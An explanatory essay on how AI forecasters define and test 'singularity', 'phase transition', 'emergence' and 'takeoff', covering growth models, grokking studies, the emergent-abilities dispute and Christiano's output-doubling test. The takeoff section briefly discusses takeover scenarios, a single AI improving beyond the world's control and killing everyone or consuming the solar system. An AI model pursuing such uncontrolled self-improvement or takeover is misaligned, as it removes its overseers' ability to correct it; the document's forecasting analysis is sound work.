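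Suppose an important measure of AI capability, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the usual equation, this would suggest a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and 3 trillion times after two years, but it would never become infinite. The same three figures also fit a curve that becomes infinite in month twenty.

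*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a "falsifiable" test of the kind that Ord's result undermines. Researchers would use a moving window of recent data to estimate the elasticity, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%, and check whether it is significantly above 1. In the usual equation the elasticity is r, so the test makes sense there. But when the speed of improvement is A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level even though there is no singularity. The proposal also requires that upper limits on growth do not take effect, but researchers can check that only for the period they have observed.

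More data would not necessarily show whether growth is heading for a singularity. Growth at a rate of A log A never reaches one, yet for every value of A between about 3 and 3 quadrillion it is faster than growth at a rate of A^1.1, which does.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence against one. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which a company can measure, unlike a singularity.

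In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, where it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong version because it is mathematically exact. A quantity that becomes infinite passes every threshold, so nobody has to agree on one. But he also accepts that physical limits make infinite intelligence impossible, so his definition describes an event that he does not expect to happen.

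In Kendiukhov's model, people improve AI exponentially until it matches them, and then AI takes over the work of improving itself and r becomes 2. With illustrative numbers, the first stage takes about ten years and the second about two. Data from the first stage are the same whatever happens in the second, and Kendiukhov says that nobody can work out the later equation from the current trend.

Ord defends singular models by arguing that such a curve could fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, even if it stops fitting before the end. Researchers can test this if they name the data, the period and the rival curve in advance.

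### Fitting the curve to history

The best-known attempt reached its deadline three weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. They found

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. This is almost exactly the case r = 2. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years, and the "Friday, 13 November" in the paper's full title was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek*. On the day itself, Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that the population had passed 8 billion and that many countries were more worried about low birth rates.

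Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the population was ahead of the formula's prediction. It then fell behind. For 2016 the formula gives about 17 billion people, more than twice the real number, and Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should by then have been doubling every five years. Someone who checked in 1994 would have found that the formula fit two thousand years of data and had made three decades of successful forecasts, just before it failed.

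The prediction failed, but Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some limit to intervene. The 1960 paper does discuss a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by cutting family size to a little over two children.

Other researchers still predict a singularity, but at a different date. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and found a hyperbolic period that began around 1700 and extrapolates to a singularity in 2030. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic indices, and interprets it as a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour". Such a transition is more believable than an infinite population, but the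 prediction is much harder to refute because the fall in birth rates could count as the transition.

Economists and forecasters have had a similar dispute about output. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. If a quantity y has a growth rate of s·y^B, with s constant, then B = 0 gives exponential growth and every B above zero leads to a singularity. Kremer's finding corresponds to B = 1. One sceptical paper was criticised for shifting between two definitions of hyperbolic growth. It mostly tested B = 1, but in places its wording suggested that it had rejected every B above zero.

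David Roodman's estimate of the exponent B for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, which contradicts Kremer's proportionality but still implies a singularity. An economy on such a curve that was now growing by 3% a year would reach the asymptote in 1/(0.03 × B) years, which is 33 years for B = 1 and 61 years for B = 0.55.

A clear definition has not ended the dispute, because the data are poor. A regression on population estimates up to 1700, many of which are guesses, gives a range for B from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. Sceptics also think growth accelerated in a few episodes with separate causes, such as the spread of farming, rather than along one curve. Even if they are right, another acceleration could follow. Hanson, who sees history this way, extrapolated from past episodes to a future era in which output doubles in days or weeks.

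Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied the method to AI, partly as a joke, by fitting a hyperbola to each of five measures of progress. The measures were scores on a general-knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour. For each, Pedersen tried different dates for the asymptote to find the best fit. Only the count of papers had a best date, on a Tuesday in 2034. A straight line fitted the other four at least as well, and one of them had only two data points. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement was accelerating.

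The exercise shows how easily someone can produce a date, and Pedersen is open about how little supports this one. But the conclusion about machines depends on the scales. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential improvement. Test scores cannot rise above 100%, so they could not have shown a singularity however much the machines improved. Even the count of papers is weak evidence, because a hyperbola also fits better than a straight line when growth is only exponential.

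### Nordhaus's threshold of 20%

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), used a finite threshold, defining a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. A statistical office could in principle observe this, though prices are still difficult to compare in a rapidly changing economy.

In Nordhaus's model, businesses produce goods with labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and the like, which improves at a steady rate. Growth depends on how easily information capital can replace labour. If the two are poor substitutes, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If they are good enough substitutes, businesses rely more and more on the input that is improving quickly, and growth accelerates. In one simulation, with technology improving by 10% a year, growth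 "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. The growth rate rises exponentially but never becomes infinite, which puts Nordhaus's singularity in the same class as A log A. Kendiukhov complains that Nordhaus does not distinguish this kind of growth from growth that does become infinite.

Nordhaus derived signs that should appear as a singularity approaches and looked for them in American data up to about 2015:

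| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity of substitution above 1) | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
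| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share rose slowly | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

He concluded that the singularity "is not near". The tests are useful because each could have given the opposite result, and because anyone can repeat them with newer figures. His dates are less reliable because he extended slow trends in a straight line, although his own model predicts that growth will speed up.

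The tests also cover only one route to rapid growth. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. AI does not improve itself in the model, so the tests provide little direct evidence about Ord's feedback loop. If AI sped up research inside a few companies, the effect might not appear in national statistics for years.

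Readers can miss such differences when the word stays the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nordhaus's estimate of 100 years or more in a discussion that also uses "software-only singularity" to mean hyperbolic growth driven by software research. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the version Nordhaus published in 2021, one participant thought the tests were evidence against a singularity soon but did not refute Roodman's projection. They thought decades of relative stagnation should delay the projected acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years.

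### Thorstad's attack on the growth assumptions

A stated definition also gives critics something specific to attack. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides the hypothesis into three parts: the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of AI systems; it grows at an accelerating rate through self-improvement; and this continues until there is a fundamental break in human history, with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concentrates on the growth and grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level.

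He first argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up the pace of Moore's law only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.
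- One bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster.
- Physical limits on energy, materials and the size of transistors stop rapid growth sooner or later.
- Intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

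The last reason is the weakest, because it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning, so Thorstad would need to explain why Elo is the better measure. The argument from bottlenecks is stronger, and Ord's work supports it. If a single step always takes a month, the generation time can never fall below a month, which rules out singular growth.

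Diminishing returns do not settle the matter either, as a model that Ord discusses shows. Suppose AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, the exponent r is

r = 1 + λ − β.

Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers working at once. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is at most 1. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, ideas are getting harder to find, as Thorstad says, but r is 1.3 and the continuous model still has a singularity. The two sides could narrow their disagreement by estimating λ and β, although they would still have to assume that both values stay the same at much higher levels of capability.

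Thorstad makes a related point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that more intelligent designers will build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence is the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could design. Thorstad objects that this evidence is "local rather than global" because it concerns one moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically, but his version also applies to sceptics, because a slowdown in the data, even a long one, cannot show that growth will never take off again.

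The hypothesis Thorstad disputes requires only enormous growth, not infinite growth, so his objections could succeed even though testing for a mathematical singularity would be impossible. They do not address the less dramatic possibility that AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The growth curve would then keep its shape, with no singularity and no super-exponential growth. Ord points out that each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress, which could be dangerous enough.

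## Is anything in AI a phase transition?

In mathematics, a phase transition is a kind of singularity, a point where a quantity that describes a large system jumps or stops changing smoothly. Strictly, this can happen only in an infinitely large system. The term is still easier to test than infinite growth, because researchers can often build larger versions of a system and see whether the change gets sharper. Some have done this with small neural networks, and a few of the changes they found come close to what physicists mean by a phase transition. The evidence for large language models is weaker, and writers who apply the term to whole societies have not said what to measure.

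### Magnets and infinity

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) uses a simple model of these atoms to explain how physicists classify phase transitions. Physicists vary control parameters, here the temperature and the external magnetic field, and track an order parameter, here the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms align.

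In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. If an experimenter slowly reverses the field around a cold magnet, the magnetisation flips from one direction to the other. Boiling is also first-order, because the density drops abruptly when water turns to steam. In a continuous (or second-order) transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. With no external field, the magnetisation of a heated magnet shrinks to zero at a critical temperature and stays at zero above it, so its graph against temperature has a sharp corner.

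Physicists calculate such behaviour by adding up a term for every possible arrangement of the atoms. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and field, so any finite sum does too, and only an infinite sum can have a jump or a corner. At a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, physicists still could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put it to a vote.

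A finite system has a steep but smooth curve instead. Suppose N atomic magnets are locked together so that they point the same way. In a field of strength h, in suitable units, their average magnetisation is tanh(Nh), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When h is 0.01, the average is 0.01 for one atom, 0.76 for a hundred atoms and over 0.9999 for a thousand. A small piece of iron has more than 10²⁰ atoms, so no instrument could distinguish its curve from a jump.

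Kadanoff concludes that phase transitions are, strictly speaking, something people extrapolate from the behaviour of large objects. This hardly matters for iron, but it matters more for a network with a few thousand neurons, because some changes, which physicists call crossovers, look abrupt at one size but stay smooth however large the system becomes. A steep curve measured at only one size cannot show whether a change is a crossover or a phase transition.

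### Grokking

Researchers have tested the term most thoroughly on grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A small network is trained, for example, to add numbers modulo 97, as if on a clock with 97 hours. It soon memorises the sums in its training data but fails on the others. Long after it seems to have stopped learning, it starts to get the other sums right, often suddenly.

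Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition from the equations of two simple networks. Their order parameter Φ measures how closely a neuron's incoming weights match a feature of the rule that the network should learn. They showed that the probability of each value of Φ has roughly the form

p(Φ) ∝ e^(−d·S(Φ)),

where d grows with the size of the system. S is like a landscape with valleys, and when d is large, a neuron is almost certain to be in the deepest one. With little data, the deepest valley is at Φ = 0, where neurons ignore the feature. As the data increase or the noise in training falls, other valleys become equally deep, and some neurons move into them while the rest stay behind. Rubin and colleagues compare these neurons to droplets forming in a vapour. They trained 200 networks at each of several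 sizes, and the change became sharper as the networks grew, as the theory predicted.

However, they analysed networks that had finished training, so their transition happens as the data or the noise changes, whereas grokking usually refers to a delay during training. One of their approximations also removes the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, which is what makes grokking noticeable. They derived a phase transition in what a network learns, and it is less directly connected to the delay.

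Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, complain that researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to one training run and declare a transition. They trained networks to add modulo a prime p and used p as the size of the system, since a larger prime makes the task bigger without changing the network. Their control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums included in the training data. To calculate their order parameter, they divided the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions by the variation along all the others, then took the logarithm. The result is high when a few patterns dominate.

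Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and ten fractions. Larger primes gave steeper curves. When they plotted a statistic that physicists use to locate transitions, the curves for different primes crossed near the same fraction, about 0.39. The differences between networks peaked in this region, and the peak kept growing with larger primes, whereas in a crossover it would level off. A denser experiment with primes up to 397 strengthened the case against a crossover but put the threshold at about 0.42. They also state which results would have counted against a transition, such as crossing points that drifted as the primes increased.

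This is good evidence, but it is an extrapolation. The peak could level off at larger primes, especially since the network's width was fixed. The paper also compares its preferred formula with only one formula for a crossover, and it does not establish the type of transition. One sign in the largest systems pointed to a first-order transition, but the networks did not split into the two distinct groups expected when two phases coexist.

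Other researchers describe grokking differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, use the squared size of the network's weights as the order parameter and treat training time as a kind of temperature. They estimate five critical exponents, numbers physicists use to describe behaviour near a continuous transition, and their direct measurements agree with the theory to within 1–10%. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how the largest cascades of change during training grow with the size of the model. Across eight model sizes, the exponent for this growth is 0.90 before the network generalises and 1.20 afterwards. Bi and colleagues would object to this measure of size, because they think changing the network produces a different system rather than a larger version of the same one.

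These accounts cannot all be complete descriptions of the same transition, but researchers can compare them because each names the quantities involved. If each account contained only the claim that the network "suddenly improves", readers could not tell that the accounts disagree.

### From induction heads to looser uses

An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to follow. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that such heads form abruptly during training, at about the time models get better at using information from earlier in a text. They used "phase change" to describe training curves, but later writers made the finding sound more definite. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), for example, states that Olsson and colleagues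 "documented a phase transition".

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) have since developed a strict theory of one part of the process, in which a network learns to copy the previous token (a word, part of a word or symbol). They use two order parameters, one for how evenly the network attends to the whole text and one for how strongly it attends to the previous position. The control parameter is the amount of training data. For networks with softmax attention, the standard kind, the theory predicts a first-order transition, and in their experiments the error dropped abruptly at about 300 training examples. With a simplified "linear" attention, they found a continuous transition, in which the network starts to attend to everything equally, followed by a slow crossover to copying.

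No one would have expected this difference from the term "abrupt learning." Lavie and colleagues also point out that measuring how long each stage takes cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover. But they studied a one-layer network on a single artificial task, so they have not shown that a commercial language model goes through a phase transition when its induction heads form.

Other papers apply less of the physics. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Several measures of the model's vocabulary changed together when it began to produce whole words instead of fragments, and Hong and Hong propose the coherence of its words as an order parameter. They used only one size of model, so the change could be a crossover. They also cite Yasaman Bahri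 and colleagues, who consider "phase transition" a metaphor in deep learning because networks in training are far from the equilibrium that the standard theory assumes.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) defines a phase transition operationally and makes no claim about infinite systems. The study varies a setting that controls how far training on human preferences can move a model from its starting point. It counts a change as a phase transition if a summary statistic shifts markedly over a narrow range of the setting, the result depends on the path taken to reach it, and repeated runs near the boundary end differently. Other researchers could test a model against this definition and find that the model does not meet it. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) likewise maps where AI agents start to fail as tasks get larger and their parts more interdependent. It calls the result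 an "operational finite-grid boundary", which is more accurate than the "phase transition" in its title.

*The Geometry of Thought* makes an even looser comparison with physics. It reports that the internal representations of legal reasoning have 45% fewer dimensions in a model with 70 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion, and compares this to symmetry-breaking. Data from two model sizes cannot show whether the change between them was abrupt.

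Even a careful measurement can show a phase transition that comes from the measuring method. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly fed models' output back to them and tracked whether small disturbances survived. At a critical level of randomness, two exponents matched those of a well-studied phase transition. This transition came from the probe. When a model always chose the likeliest next token, it could get stuck repeating one token for ever, and in one model 18 of 24 random starts ended this way, on a line break. A different construction without this trap showed no transition.

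### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started a larger argument about whether the abrupt changes are in AI or in how it is measured. The paper called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a typical graph, models perform no better than chance up to some size and then improve sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, this happened at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

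Wei and colleagues described this pattern as a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that people would not have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Physicists also use the term for changes they can predict, such as water boiling.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, all ten are right with probability p¹⁰:

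| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the share of perfect answers increases more than fivefold. A small model can also seem to have no ability, because at p = 0.5 it will most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that errors are not really independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence resemble the published ones.

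They then tested the idea. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

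In physics terms, they argued that their opponents had chosen a bad order parameter. Longer answers make the curve steeper, as adding atoms does in a magnet, but the steep part also moves toward p = 1. Half of all answers are perfect at p = 0.933 for ten tokens and at p = 0.993 for a hundred, so the curves do not settle on a fixed threshold below p = 1.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, and found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which do not require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too.

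Later studies found jumps that a change of metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against how well a model predicts text rather than against its size. On two large multiple-choice tests, performance began to improve only once the prediction error fell below a threshold, even under the continuous metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained from different random starting points fell into two groups, successes and failures, on a continuous measure of error. This split resembles two coexisting phases more closely than a single steep curve does.

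*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This is a strong argument against the claim that emergence is only a matter of metrics, but it does not make the change a phase transition. Layers come in whole numbers, so even a small network can cross this threshold by adding one layer.

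Others accept that larger models do better but explain the improvement through more familiar skills. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside networks during training. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour come from changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

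A smooth metric is not always the better one. Someone who dictates a ten-digit account number needs all ten digits to be right, so for them the rise from 11% to 60% is real. Whether a model has become useful is a separate question from whether its workings have changed abruptly, and the word "emergent" made it easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

### A stricter sense of "emergence"

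Confusion about the term "emergence" has hampered discussions among journalists, researchers and members of Congress, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to restore the term's meaning in the study of complex systems. There, a property is emergent, whether or not it appears suddenly, if people can describe and predict a system with a few large-scale variables and ignore most of the details. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows without tracking any molecules.

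On this view, test scores are not enough, and researchers must look inside a model for a simpler internal description that explains its success. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board. Such a picture would be a good example of emergence even though nobody had made the network larger, but later work suggested that it might be a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a sudden improvement can be unremarkable, since a program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and nobody would call the result emergent.

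Krakauer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that jumps in test scores are like phase transitions. It is unclear that abilities have distinct phases, and "scale" is not a single quantity like temperature, because it combines text and parameters, which depend on one another in complicated ways. The point about scale is a good objection to graphs that compare models from different companies, but a weaker objection to the work of Bi and colleagues, who changed the fraction of training data and kept the network fixed.

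Their definition would also separate emergence from sudden jumps in performance, which people often treat as the same thing. A model could develop a simple internal description gradually, and this would still be emergence. If a model failed every test until it had one more layer, that jump alone would not count as emergence. The definition is harder to apply than a test score, however, because they do not say how much simpler the internal description has to be.

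### Societies without an order parameter

Writers about society usually keep only the idea of rapid change. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that history contains no true singularities, only "phase transitions, rapid but still governable shifts". The examples include the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons, the internet and the invention of writing, although Makrehchi says writing spread slowly over centuries. "Governable" has no counterpart in physics. It also makes the term reassuring, whereas Wei and colleagues used it for changes that nobody could foresee.

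Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. They include whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months, and whether simple trends continue to predict how well AI performs. These tests are useful, but none of them identifies an order parameter or a threshold. If the trends suddenly failed, Makrehchi would count this as evidence for a singularity, whereas Wei and colleagues would call it a phase transition.

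In a footnote to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) explains that "singularity" means a critical threshold with rapid and fundamental shifts, "similar to phase transitions", rather than literally infinite acceleration. In the main text, however, the singularity is a period in which a very long exponential and accelerating trend continues. An exponential curve grows by the same proportion every year and has no critical threshold, so the argument does not support the threshold that the comparison suggests.

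A testable claim about society would need an order parameter, a control parameter and some reason to expect a threshold. Suppose that firms are deciding whether to use AI for a certain kind of work, and that each is more likely to do so if others do, because suppliers and customers adapt. Let x be the share of firms that use it, a the advantage of using it, and c the strength of the firms' influence on one another. A simple rule, equivalent to a standard model of a magnet, is

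x = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + c(x − 0.5))).

If c is less than 4, x rises smoothly as a increases. If c is 6, x climbs slowly to 21% and then, when a passes about 0.42, jumps to 96%. The jump is hard to undo because most firms keep using AI until a falls to about −0.42.

Economists could look for evidence against such a claim. They could estimate how strongly firms influence one another, check whether adoption is more abrupt where that influence is stronger, and, if the price of AI falls and then rises, see whether firms drop it at the same price at which they adopted it. The model may well be wrong, but a forecaster who uses it specifies what to measure.

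If this forecaster wrote "rapid change" instead of "phase transition", readers would no longer learn that the change has a threshold, that firms influence one another and that going back is difficult. The forecaster could state all three in plain words. Makrehchi's sentence would lose nothing from the same substitution, because "rapid but still governable shifts" already covers everything the paper means by the term.

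## What happened when forecasters put numbers on "takeoff"?

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which it transforms the economy. People argued for years about whether it would be slow or fast, but they used these words in incompatible senses. In 2018, Christiano proposed a definition based on the growth of world output, which economists already estimate. This definition helped forecasters make checkable predictions and see where they disagreed. However, it suited some views better than others, and readers still took "slow" in its ordinary sense.

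### Slow by which measure?

When Matthew Barnett asked people what they meant by "slow takeoff" or "fast takeoff", they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. In 2020 he collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff by how long it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to one far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He called takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* objects that the number of days matters less than how much safety work people can do in them. If better tools had already made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, a ten-day takeoff would allow as much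 work as 1,000 days at today's pace.

Hanson argued that AI, in his case software copies of human brains, could make economic output double within months. Barnett still lists this as a "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, because Hanson expected many projects to advance together. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve so quickly that the rest of the world could not control it, which people called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". In that debate, "slow" meant roughly that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

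Barnett had written about "continuous" takeoff, in which AI develops roughly as people would expect from extrapolating past progress. He based this on the work of Katja Grace, who measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 20 at once, the jump equals ten years of progress. Whether a change counts as continuous depends on which period someone extrapolates from. Someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have badly underestimated progress in the 1800s, so the industrial revolution could count as a discontinuity even though it took decades.

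Suppose someone expects many companies to go from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months, in line with existing trends. That takeoff would be slow in the sense used in the debate with Hanson, moderate on Bostrom's timescale, and continuous by Barnett's definition.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, this does not happen. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so the question is whether the world will have four years of growth averaging about 19% before it has a year of 100% growth.

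Here are two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100:

| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 50% | 270 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 100% | 541 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 100% | 1,081 | 150% | 299 |

In the slow takeoff, output more than doubles over four years, from 105 at the end of year 1 to 270 at the end of year 5, before it first doubles in a single year. In the fast takeoff, output grows by less than 13% over any four years before the sudden jump. Output is also higher in the slow takeoff the whole time, and by the end of year 7 it is more than three times as large as in the fast takeoff.

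Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that people would build very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI, and that the weaker systems would transform the economy. The strongest AI would then arrive in a world that was already changing rapidly. He could therefore expect both a slow takeoff and an intelligence explosion, with the explosion coming after several years of very fast growth.

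With a numerical definition, people could look for precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* used estimates of world output since prehistory to check whether each doubling in n years had followed an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found only two apparent exceptions, and the industrial revolution was not one of them. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. The other exception, around the beginning of farming, is less certain because the records are sparse.

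Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) used Christiano's definition, and in April 2025 the forecasting site's users gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. A related question, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020), stood at only 43%. A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition includes a four-year doubling, so it cannot be more likely than such a doubling. Either the two groups of forecasters disagreed, or those answering the first question were counting doublings after 2050 or ignoring futures in which growth never takes off.

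Barnett calls that last possibility "no takeoff", and Christiano's two categories don't classify it sensibly. They define a fast takeoff as the absence of a slow one, so, read literally, they would count an economy that grew by 3% a year forever as having a fast takeoff.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to an essay by Christiano. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no year of 3,000% growth. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling of world output would come before a faster one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a doubling.

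So the test puts Yudkowsky in the same category as an optimist who thinks that growth will jump from 3% to 150% and make everyone rich. He also couldn't collect on a bet that used this test if he is right, because everyone would be dead.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much AI would change the world before it became incredibly intelligent. Christiano thought that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky thought that a system could have 95% of the technology and far less than 10% of the impact, as chimpanzees do compared with humans. He also expected institutions to keep many of the early gains from having much effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if other steps take most of the time, and an AI that can drive a car still needs permission to use the road.

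Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He thought a different process might give a smoother result, but that nobody had shown it would.

Christiano's definition is exact but not neutral between these views. It uses economic output to measure AI's progress towards great power, which is reasonable if increasingly powerful AI makes the economy grow increasingly fast, but Yudkowsky denied that premise. A survey based on the test could show how many people expect a slow takeoff without showing why the others don't.

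### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This point could come years before or after economic growth accelerates.

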